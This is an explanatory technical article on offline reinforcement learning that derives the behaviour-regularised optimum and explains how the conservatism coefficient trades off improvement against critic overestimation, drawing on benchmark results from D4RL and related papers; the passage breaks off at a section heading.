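# Conservatism strength in offline reinforcement learning: the penalty for leaving the data, and how to tune it

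## Learning from a fixed dataset, and the penalty for leaving it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that produces decision-making rules from a fixed set of past records. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what happens, adjusts and acts again. Offline methods collect no new data during training, and nobody uses the resulting rule until training is over. Most of these methods keep the rule near the behaviour in the records, very often with a penalty whose weight is set by one coefficient.

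Learning from a fixed dataset suits work in which experiments are dangerous or slow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as an example. No clinic would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals hold long treatment histories that include physicians' choices. Robots can practise, but practice takes time, and the attraction for them is reusing data from earlier tasks. A kitchen robot with logs of cooking onion-and-meat soup and carrot-and-cucumber soup might learn to make onion-and-carrot soup from the logs alone.

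### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a hospital has recorded, hour by hour, how its physicians dosed a drug. The *state* s is the patient's recorded condition at a given hour, such as blood pressure and test results. The *action* a is the dose. The *reward* r is a number the designer assigns to each step, for instance 0 for every hour in the ward and 1 for a discharge in good health. The *next state* s′ is the patient's condition an hour later. Each row of the dataset D has the form (s, a, r, s′).

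A *policy* π(a|s) assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The formula assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Medical records rarely do, so Levine and colleagues suggest using a version with partly hidden states for them, but the simpler version is enough to explain the penalty.

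### The critic, and the action that is not in the data

Most of the methods at issue here train two things side by side: the policy, and a *critic* that estimates how good each action is. The critic approximates the Q-function, Q(s,a), which is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The Q-function satisfies a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

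$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

The value of a dose now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. To turn the equation into a training procedure, the program computes the right-hand side for each row of data and moves Q(s,a) towards it. This step is the Bellman backup. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a squared error to minimise:

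$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D,\; a'\sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stops the target from jumping at every training step.

The record supplies four of the five quantities in that expression: s, a, r and s′. The fifth, a′, comes from the learned policy. Suppose the physician gave 2 mg in the first hour and 3 mg in the second, but the policy under training would give 8 mg in the second. The backup then uses Q(s′, 8 mg). If no physician ever gave 8 mg to a patient in that condition, the critic's value is a guess extrapolated from other doses and other patients, and that guess goes into the target for the first hour. A program that could experiment would eventually give the 8 mg and observe the result. Offline training can't test the guess this way, and because the critic trains on its own estimates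 (*bootstrapping*), an error in the guess can spread to other states.

Learning cannot forbid every departure from the records, because a policy can only outperform the recorded behaviour by doing something different. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. They call the resulting difficulty *distribution shift*, meaning that the program fits the critic and the policy on one distribution of states and actions and then uses them on another. Different doses also lead to patients in different conditions, so the states drift along with the actions. Limiting how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour limits the drift in states too.

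### The behaviour policy

Penalising departures from the recorded behaviour requires a definition of that behaviour. Real datasets often record several decision-makers, who may disagree. Wu and colleagues define the *behaviour policy* π_b(a|s) as the frequency of each action in the whole dataset, given the state. Suppose that for a certain condition, 70% of the rows come from a physician who always gives 2 mg and 30% from one who always gives 8 mg. Then π_b gives 2 mg with probability 0.7 and 8 mg with probability 0.3, although neither physician chose at random.

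The definition always yields a policy, but it can discard information. For instance, some simulated navigation data come from controllers that record which waypoints they have passed, so their actions depend on more than the current state. A policy that conditions only on the current state cannot reproduce their behavior exactly.

π_b is unknown, so many methods estimate it by training a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Behaviour cloning* uses this kind of supervised imitation to produce the final policy, ignoring the rewards. For a policy that outputs a single action π(s), the usual version minimises the squared error (π(s) − a)², which works poorly when the data mix different habits. For the two physicians above, the squared error is smallest at the average dose, 3.8 mg, which neither of them gave.

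Cloning can do poorly on long tasks even when every recorded action is correct. Levine and colleagues reproduce a bound from Ross and others showing that if the clone errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε. An early mistake may lead to a state outside the data, where the clone has nothing to imitate and keeps making mistakes. If an expert labeled the states that the clone itself reaches, the growth would fall to Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

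### Measuring the departure

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the learned policy and the behaviour policy in a state s it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b\big) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi_b(a|s)\big]$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, and the order of the arguments matters a good deal. Here are both directions for four candidate policies, with the two physicians' data as π_b and natural logarithms:

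| Learned policy π | KL(π ‖ π_b) | KL(π_b ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the data (70% 2 mg, 30% 8 mg) | 0 | 0 |
| Always 2 mg | 0.36 | infinite |
| Always 8 mg | 1.20 | infinite |
| Copies the data half the time, otherwise gives 20 mg, which is not in the data | infinite | 0.69 |

KL(π‖π_b) averages over the actions that the learned policy takes. The penalty is large if those actions are rare in the data and infinite if they never occur there, but dropping an action that the data contain adds only a moderate amount. KL(π_b‖π) averages over the recorded actions, so it heavily penalises the policy for leaving any of them out and only mildly penalises new ones. Maximum-likelihood cloning minimises KL(π_b‖π). KL(π‖π_b) is the more natural choice for improving on mixed data without straying from it, because it lets the policy drop a physician's bad habit but heavily penalises a dose that never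 appears in the data. In practice π_b is an estimate that rarely assigns exactly zero probability to any action, so the penalty for unseen actions is large but finite, and its size depends on how well the estimate fits.

### The penalised objective

The policy update then maximises the critic's estimate minus the weighted divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

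The weight α is the conservatism coefficient. If α is small, the policy favours the actions with the highest critic estimates, including actions whose estimates are high only because the data contain few examples of them. If α is large, the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, including its bad decisions, and hardly improves on it.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of 2 mg at 0.6 and of 8 mg at 0.8. Copying the data incurs no penalty and scores 0.66. Always giving 8 mg scores 0.8 − 1.20α, where α is the penalty coefficient, which comes to 0.68 for α = 0.1 and 0.20 for α = 0.5. Switching to 8 mg therefore scores higher than copying only at the lower coefficient. Whether the switch is a good idea depends on whether the estimate of 0.8 is right, which can't be determined from α.

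Methods differ in where they apply the penalty. Wu and colleagues distinguish a version that applies it only in the policy update from one that also subtracts it inside the critic's target, which lowers a state's value if the policy departs from the data there. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate coefficients for the critic and the policy, and both need tuning. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in its account of the single-agent case, penalises only the policy and leaves the critic's loss unchanged.

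The choice of divergence is also open. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see no fundamental argument for preferring one measure of distance to another. Their method, TD3+BC, adds behaviour cloning (BC) to TD3, an existing actor-critic algorithm, and uses the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Squared distance is closely related to KL divergence. For two Gaussian policies with the same fixed variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

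### Two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how strong the penalty should be comes from two collections of simulated tasks. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, D4RL, which pairs fixed datasets, typically of about a million steps, with simulators in which researchers run the finished policy. Some of the datasets mix skilled and unskilled behaviour by design. Scores follow the formula 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score), so 0 matches random actions and 100 a reference expert. On a dataset from a half-trained controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Fujimoto and Gu report 36.6 for behaviour cloning and 42.8 for TD3+BC.

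*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has longer and harder tasks and reports success rates averaged over five goals per task. It is designed for policies that can reach any goal on request. For ordinary offline methods, researchers fix one goal and relabel the data with rewards for reaching it. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 68% success over 50 such tasks, against 46% for the strongest competitor.

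Scores from different dataset releases are not always comparable. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still describe D4RL as the default benchmark, but they regenerated its datasets because these depend on software that nobody maintains. They also host a separate set of walking and running tasks with stronger reference experts. The HalfCheetah expert in that set achieves 1.34 times the return of D4RL's expert, so a score of 100 represents a higher return.

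### One coefficient, several letters

Papers write the coefficient as α, λ, τ or β, and the direction changes too. TD3+BC is the case most likely to mislead. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{TD3+BC}}}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}$$

so the coefficient multiplies the critic and a larger α *weakens* the constraint. The default is 2.5. Fujimoto and Gu found little difference between 2 and 3, and some loss on certain tasks at 1, which leans towards imitation, and at 4, which leans towards the critic. Dividing the objective by λ turns it into a penalty weight of mean|Q|/2.5, or 0.4 times the typical size of the critic's estimates. The normalisation is there because the squared distance has a fixed range while Q grows with the rewards: multiply every reward by ten, and an unnormalised penalty becomes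 ten times weaker in effect.

Later papers have not kept to the original convention. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts α on the cloning term, which reverses its meaning. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes λ as a multiplier on the cloning term, but λ multiplies Q in the formula that follows.

| Work | Symbol | Multiplies | A larger value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | α | divergence | closer to the data |
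| Fujimoto and Gu | α, through λ | critic | further from the data |
| *Improving TD3-BC* | α | squared distance | closer to the data |
| *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | λ | divergence | closer to the data |
| Dong and colleagues | λ | KL divergence | closer to the data |
| Dong and colleagues | β | critic | further from the data |

Levine and colleagues, among others, also use β as a label, writing the behaviour policy as π_β. From here on, α is always the weight on the penalty, so a larger α keeps the learned policy closer to the data. The inverse temperature is β = 1/α, and the behaviour policy is π_b. Results from papers with other conventions are converted to this notation.

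## How the coefficient determines the policy

In the dosing example, choosing randomly between the two doses with the right probabilities scores higher than either copying the physicians or always giving 8 mg. At α = 0.1, the best policy gives 8 mg with probability 0.76 and scores 0.71. At α = 0.5, it gives 8 mg with probability 0.39 and scores 0.67. The same formula gives both probabilities and holds for any set of actions.

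### The optimum in one state

Take a single state and leave it out of the notation. The critic's estimates Q(a) and the behaviour policy π_b(a) are fixed, and the learned policy may be any set of probabilities that sum to one. The penalised objective is then

$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big[Q(a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}\Big]$$

To maximise it, attach a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

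$$Q(a) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} - \alpha - \mu = 0$$

Solving for π(a) gives π_b(a)·exp(Q(a)/α) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor can only be the one that makes the probabilities sum to one, so

$$\pi_\alpha(a) = \frac{\pi_b(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\alpha\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a}\pi_b(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\alpha\big)$$

This is the *tilted policy*, the behaviour policy reweighted towards actions with high estimates. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) give the same derivation in an appendix to *AWAC*. One line there has the signs of the logarithms reversed, but the final formula is right.

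Substituting the formula back into the objective confirms that it is a maximum:

$$F(\pi) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$$

Every other policy falls short of the best score, α log Z, by α times its divergence from π_α.

For any two actions, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_\alpha(a_1)}{\pi_\alpha(a_2)} = \frac{\pi_b(a_1)}{\pi_b(a_2)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

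So a gap of α between two actions' estimated values multiplies the recorded odds of the higher-valued action by e, about 2.7. The physicians' odds of 8 mg against 2 mg are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The estimate for 8 mg is higher by 0.2, so at α = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of e² to 3.17, which gives the probability of 0.76 above. Adding the same number to every estimate in a state leaves the policy unchanged. An action with zero probability under π_b keeps zero probability, however high its estimate.

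*Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this update never makes the policy worse than its reference in any state, provided that Q is the reference policy's true Q-function. The guarantee does not extend to a learned critic. The paper also tests how much the reference matters, using reference policies cloned from the best, middle and worst 5% of trajectories in four D4RL datasets. The learned policy matched or beat its reference each time, but policies anchored to the best 5% performed much better than those anchored to the worst 5%.

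If π_α becomes the new reference and the critic stays the same, a second tilt doubles the exponent, and t tilts are equivalent to one tilt with coefficient α/t. Repeatedly updating the reference can therefore take the policy far from the data even when α is large. Hu and colleagues' method repeats the tilt in this way, but re-estimates the critic each round. Their practical version needed a second penalty for moving away from the original data, because approximate updates let errors build up from round to round.

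### From copying to the greedy action

When α is very large, every exponent Q(a)/α is close to zero and π_α is close to π_b. As α approaches zero, all the probability goes to the *greedy* action, the one with the highest critic estimate among those with nonzero probability in the data. If that action is unique and has probability p under π_b, the KL divergence approaches its upper limit of −log p, which is 4.61 for an action that makes up 1% of the data.

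Between these limits the divergence rises steadily as α falls. Dong and colleagues prove this using the inverse temperature β = 1/α and the function ψ(β) = log Z. Differentiating ψ once gives the mean of Q under the tilted policy, and differentiating it again gives the variance. The logarithm of π_α(a)/π_b(a) is βQ(a) − ψ(β), and its average under the tilted policy is the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\|\pi_b) = \beta\psi'(\beta) - \psi(\beta)$$

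In the derivative of the right-hand side, the two ψ′ terms cancel and βψ″ remains:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\|\pi_b) = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}[Q] \;\ge\; 0$$

The variance is zero only if the critic rates all the available actions equally. Otherwise, each divergence value above zero and below the ceiling corresponds to exactly one α, so a user can choose a divergence and let a program search for the matching α.

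How quickly the divergence grows as α falls depends on the critic. Near β = 0 the divergence is about ½β² times the variance of Q under the behaviour policy, so halving a large α roughly quadruples a small divergence. With the same coefficient, the policy barely moves in a state where the critic's estimates for different actions are nearly equal and moves a lot where they are far apart. The result also assumes a fixed critic. During training the critic changes along with the policy, so a run with a lower α is not guaranteed to end further from the data.

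### Three actions, one of them overrated

Suppose a state offers three actions, A, B and C, with behaviour probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The critic estimates A and B correctly, but it has few examples of C and estimates its value as 4. The behaviour policy's true expected value is 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.28. The last column shows what the tilted policy's expected value would be if the critic's estimate for C were also correct.

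| α | Probability of A, B, C | KL from π_b | Critic's estimate | True value | True value with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (copies the data) | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.68, 0.31, 0.01 | 0.0015 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.39, 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
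| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.31, 0.59 | 2.21 | 3.07 | 0.72 | 1.75 |
| near 0 (greedy) | 0, 0, 1 | 4.61 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Lowering α moves probability from A to B, which raises the true value, and towards C, which lowers it. B starts 29 times as likely as C, so the gain from B is larger at first, and the true value peaks at about 1.37 near α = 1.34. But the odds of C against B grow in proportion to exp(2/α), and C becomes more likely than B below about α = 0.59. At α = 0.5, the policy earns little more than half of what copying the data would.

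The critic's estimate rises with each reduction in α in the table because its derivative with respect to β is the variance of Q, which is never negative. Between α = 1.5 and α = 1, the estimate rises by 0.24 while the true value falls by 0.02. If the critic were accurate, every reduction in α would have helped. The best coefficient therefore depends on the critic's error and can't be found from the estimates alone.

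### Why the coefficient depends on the reward scale

KL divergence has no units and Q has the units of reward, so α also has the units of reward. It is the estimated reward that the policy must gain to justify one more unit of divergence. In the example, multiplying every reward by ten at α = 1 has the same effect as lowering α to 0.1. In either case, the policy chooses C more than 99.99% of the time.

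The discount factor has a similar effect. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and to 100 at γ = 0.99, and differences in value between actions can grow in the same way if the actions' consequences last. The choice of divergence also matters. Wu and colleagues searched coefficients from 0.1 to 10 for KL and from 3 to 300 for maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from the two policies. KL looked worse when they reused the settings tuned for maximum mean discrepancy, but not when they tuned each separately.

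TD3+BC divides by the average absolute value of Q, which compensates for the reward scale and makes the policy's gradient steps more similar in size across tasks. Fujimoto and Gu compute this average on each minibatch and treat it as a constant when they differentiate.

Scaling the penalty by the average size of Q doesn't produce a setting that suits every task. The 2022 paper *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* trains two-handed robots and replaces the default coefficient of 2.5 with 0.2, which worked better. In the notation used here, that raises the penalty weight from 0.4 to 5 times the average size of Q, a 12.5-fold increase.

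Dividing by the size of Q also makes the penalty depend on the overall level of Q, although only differences between actions matter. Adding 100 to all three estimates in the example leaves the KL optimum unchanged, but it raises the average size of Q on the data from 1.32 to 101.32, so the rule used by TD3+BC would make the penalty 77 times as heavy. A constant bonus at every step can have this effect in a long task.

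Even on a fixed scale, the same coefficient can let the policy move much further from the data in one state than in another. Suppose the recorded doses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and Q rises with the dose at a constant slope g. The tilted policy is then the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by gσ²/α. If the standard deviation of the physicians' doses is 1 mg in one state and 0.1 mg in another, the shift is a hundred times larger in the first. A squared-distance penalty with weight w shifts the dose by g/(2w) in both states, because the penalty doesn't depend on the spread. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving each state its own weight, which is larger where the recorded actions vary little.

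### In the policy update alone, or in the critic as well

The formula takes Q as given, but the penalty can also change Q. Wu and colleagues use the term *policy regularisation* in their BRAC framework (behavior regularized actor critic) for penalising only the policy update. The critic then learns the ordinary value of the learned policy, and the penalty affects it only through the actions the policy supplies for the targets. TD3+BC works this way. Its protection against overestimation in the critic comes from TD3, which uses the smaller of two critic estimates (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

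BRAC's *value penalty* also changes the critic's target, which becomes

$$r + \gamma\Big(\bar{Q}(s',a') - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi_b(\cdot|s')\big)\Big)$$

Suppose the next state s′ is the three-action state, with α = 0.5. Policy regularisation passes back the critic's average estimate of 3.07. The value penalty passes back 3.07 − 0.5 × 2.21 = 1.96, which is closer to the true value of 0.72 but still far too high. At α = 1, policy regularisation passes back 1.82 and the value penalty 1.52, against a true value of 1.35. The value penalty therefore reduces the overestimate but does not eliminate it. As α approaches zero, the deduction vanishes and both versions pass back 4.

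Including the penalty in the critic's targets also lowers the value of an action that leads to states where the policy will have to depart from the data, even when the action itself is common. If the policy diverges by 0.30 in every state, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the accumulated penalties eventually lower the critic's estimates by 29.7, while the penalty in each policy update is only 0.30. The same α can therefore have quite different effects depending on whether the penalty is included in the critic's targets or only in the policy update.

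Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million steps each per robot. The data came from half-trained controllers with varying amounts of added noise. For every variant and robot, the researchers tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the best combination. The value penalty performed slightly better in most cases, with all four divergences they tried, but was also slightly more sensitive to its settings. They chose those settings by running the policies in the simulator. Someone with only a dataset cannot do that, and might reasonably prefer the less sensitive version even if it performs slightly worse.

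### Weighted imitation

A program can also skip the penalty and train the policy to imitate π_α directly. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), and Nair and colleagues both do this. They fit a neural network π_θ by minimising KL(π_α‖π_θ) over the recorded states, which means making actions drawn from π_α as probable as possible. Nobody has samples from π_α, but it equals π_b times a known weight, and the dataset holds samples from π_b. The program can therefore use the recorded actions and weight each one:

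$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(A(s,a)/\alpha\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\Big]$$

This is behaviour cloning with better actions weighted more heavily. It needs no separate model of π_b, and the policy update evaluates the critic only on actions in the data. A(s,a) is the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the state. In the exact formula, subtracting V(s) makes no difference because Z absorbs it. But both methods omit Z, so V(s) affects how much each state counts relative to the others. Without the subtraction, states in which every action has a high value would dominate the training. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial in their experiments.

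On three tasks for a simulated robot hand, Nair and colleagues got better results by omitting Z than by estimating it from ten sampled actions per state. With the estimate, the success rates after further training on new experience were 84% for rotating a pen, 0% for opening a door and 0% for moving an object to its target. Without Z, they were 98%, 95% and 54%. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimate did more harm than the correction did good. Z depends only on the state, so omitting it changes how much each state counts but not the relative weights of actions within a state.

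The weights can become extreme. In the three-action state with V = 1.32 and α = 0.5, a record of A has weight 0.53, a record of B 3.9 and a record of C 213. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can make the gradients explode. A cap also changes the policy that training aims for. In this example, a cap of 20 would lower the probability of C from 0.59 to 0.12 and raise the true value from 0.72 to 1.55. How strongly the method holds the policy to the data therefore depends on the cap as well as α.

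AWR and AWAC also use different advantage estimates in the exponent. AWR estimates advantages from the rewards that followed each recorded action, so on a fixed dataset it measures improvement over the behaviour policy. AWAC trains a critic for the current policy, so the critic's targets again include actions that policy chooses. The policy update uses only recorded actions, but the critic's errors about unseen actions can still affect the weights. Both derivations start from a fixed limit on the KL divergence, with α as the multiplier that enforces it, but in both methods α is then set by hand. For AWAC, Nair and colleagues used 0.3 for the manipulation tasks and 1.0 for the simulated walking and running robots.

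For the same Q, weighted imitation and the policy penalty would give the same answer if the network could represent any distribution, but they differ when the network is limited. Maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π_θ‖π_α), as the expression for F(π) shows, while weighted imitation minimises KL(π_α‖π_θ). Cai and colleagues call the first direction mode-seeking, because it can settle on one cluster of actions, and the second mean-seeking. In the dosing example at α = 0.5, weighted imitation with a single Gaussian would centre on 4.3 mg, a dose that neither physician gave. Lowering α moves that centre towards 8 mg, but a more flexible policy is the better remedy.

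### The same optimum in language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on human preferences, assumes the same optimum. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and a reward for the response replaces Q. The reference policy is usually the model before preference training. DPO's β is the weight on the KL penalty, so it plays the role of α, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same convention. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which becomes β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. When a person compares two responses to the same prompt, only the difference in reward matters, so Z cancels. DPO can therefore train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate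 reward model and without computing Z.

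## Why a weak constraint fails

In the three-action example, the critic overrated one action by a fixed amount, and the only harm came from choosing that action. But during training, the critic and the policy change together, so an overestimate for one action can raise the estimates for every state that leads to it, and a weaker penalty makes this more likely.

### How one overrated action spreads

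The critic's targets include its value estimates for unseen actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that these estimates tend to be too high, because the policy update selects for high Q-values and so favours actions that the critic overrates.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation even if the critic's errors are zero on average. Suppose a state has ten actions that don't appear in the data, all truly worth 0, and the critic's errors for them are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so the critic will overestimate the value of the chosen action by that amount. Underestimates do much less damage because the policy avoids those actions and their values rarely enter a training target.

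The backup then carries the error to earlier states. Suppose a recorded action with reward 0 leads to the three-action state, and γ is 0.99. A greedy policy would choose C there because the critic values it at 4, but C is worth 0. The target for the recorded action is therefore 3.96 too high, even though the recorded transition is correct. Ten steps before the three-action state, the estimate is still 3.6 too high. At γ = 0.9 it would be only 1.4 too high, so the problem is worse in long-term tasks, which need a higher γ.

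With the inflated estimates, the next policy update may move further towards unseen actions, which *EMaQ* (2020) describes as a "hazardous loop".

### The error recursion

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this *bootstrapping error* and propose a method, BEAR, to reduce it. Their analysis uses a backup T that assumes the best-rated action in the next state. Let Q* be the true value under the best possible policy, and define two errors for round k of training:

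$$\zeta_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|, \qquad \delta_k(s,a) = |Q_k(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}(s,a)|$$

Here ζ is the total error and δ is the error in fitting the current targets. Since applying T to Q* gives Q* again, the total error is at most the fitting error plus whatever error the targets already contained:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

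(The paper puts the maximum outside the expectation, which makes no difference if each action has only one possible outcome.) If the fitting error δ were at most d for every action in every state, the total error would eventually be at most d/(1 − γ), or 100d at γ = 0.99. But training reduces δ only on recorded actions, while the maximum is taken over all actions.

Whether the estimates diverge depends on how the critic generalises. Suppose every recorded step gives zero reward and leads back to the same state, so every true value is 0. The critic has one adjustable number, w, which starts at 1, and it values the recorded action at w and an unseen action at 1.1w. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the policy picks the unseen action, each round of training replaces w with 0.99 × 1.1w, and after 100 rounds w is about 5,000. If the policy picks the recorded action, w shrinks by 1% a round and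 approaches the correct value. Adding more rows of the same kind would not help, because every row produces the same wrong target.

### Soft actor-critic on expert data

Kumar and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm for learning by interaction, on fixed data from an expert HalfCheetah controller. They applied no penalty for leaving the data. The resulting policies earned negative returns, while the critic's estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms. Larger datasets did not close the gap between the estimates and the actual returns, even though it resembles overfitting, which more data normally reduces.

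With too weak a constraint, a method can fail even on expert data, where simply copying the actions would have worked well. An expert makes few mistakes, so the data contain little evidence of how much mistakes reduce the return. By contrast, in BEAR's experiments, TD3, which has no penalty, often did well on data from random actions, where no action is out of distribution.

The D4RL scores in Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, show a similar split. These are the results for HalfCheetah:

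| Source of the data | Behaviour cloning | SAC without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| Half-trained controller | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| Half-trained controller and expert | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| Everything recorded while a controller was learning | 38.4 | −2.4 |

Hopper and Walker2d, two other simulated robots, followed the same pattern. SAC beat cloning on all three random datasets, although a clone of random actions is easy to beat. It lost on the other nine, where it never scored above 3.5. The coverage explanation fits the last row least well. That data came from a controller that tried many things as it learned, yet SAC still scored below random actions, so variety in the data is not enough on its own.

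### One policy update or many

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) distinguish two causes of the critic's errors. The first is distribution shift. If the policy favours actions that are rare in the data, only a few rows bear on its value, so the estimate is noisy. The second is *iterative error exploitation*. Each policy update selects actions whose estimates happen to be too high, the next critic inherits those estimates, and the next update selects from them again using the same data. The resulting bias is like that of judging a model on its training examples, except that it accumulates with each round.

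One experiment compared ordinary actor-critic training, which alternates critic and policy updates many times, with a one-step method. The one-step method first learns the value of the behaviour policy, which requires no unseen actions in the targets, and then improves the policy once. Each method used a KL penalty and its best of six settings, chosen by running the policies in the simulator. On data from half-trained controllers, the one-step method scored 55.6 against 47.4 on HalfCheetah, 85.6 against 75.4 on Walker2d and 83.3 against 54.2 on Hopper.

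The iterative version often began to learn before its performance crashed, and it needed a stronger penalty to stay stable. The same α can therefore be strong enough for one update but too weak for many. On random HalfCheetah data, however, the iterative version scored 16.3, compared with 6.9 for the one-step method. A single update cannot take a policy far from random behaviour, and the iterative version had less error to exploit because the data covered every action.

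### Shift in actions and shift in states

All of these errors concern actions, and this action shift corrupts the critic during training. The backup evaluates the critic at s′, which comes from the dataset, so training never uses the value of an unrecorded state. At deployment, however, the policy's actions can lead to states outside the data, where its choices are themselves extrapolations. This state shift lowers performance but does not show up in the training losses.

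State shift can occur even if the critic's targets are sound. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a critic from implicit Q-learning, a method that builds its targets from recorded actions only. On Walker2d data from a half-trained controller, a policy that always took this critic's highest-rated action visited states well away from those in the dataset, while a policy trained by imitation stayed among them. The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the visited states for one dataset, and such maps distort distances, but the difference is clear.

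A penalty on actions limits state shift only loosely. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the KL divergence between two policies' whole trajectories is the sum of their expected divergences at each step. A divergence of 0.05 per step adds up to 50 over 1,000 steps. The objective also averages the penalty over recorded states, although the policy may diverge more in the states it reaches by itself. Levine and colleagues note that averaging the value term over recorded states also biases the estimate of the policy's return, which can lead to a worse policy, but they cite experiments that found the bias acceptable in practice.

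Zhang and colleagues describe a dataset on which an action penalty alone would probably fail. It contains many trajectories from a poor controller and a few from an expert who visits quite different states. In the expert's states, the data contain only the expert's actions, so the penalised policy imitates them from a handful of examples and soon drifts off course. The policy would do better to ignore the expert and combine the best parts of the poor controller's behaviour, but a penalty that compares actions one state at a time cannot account for how rare the expert's states are.

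### A bound on the effect of critic errors

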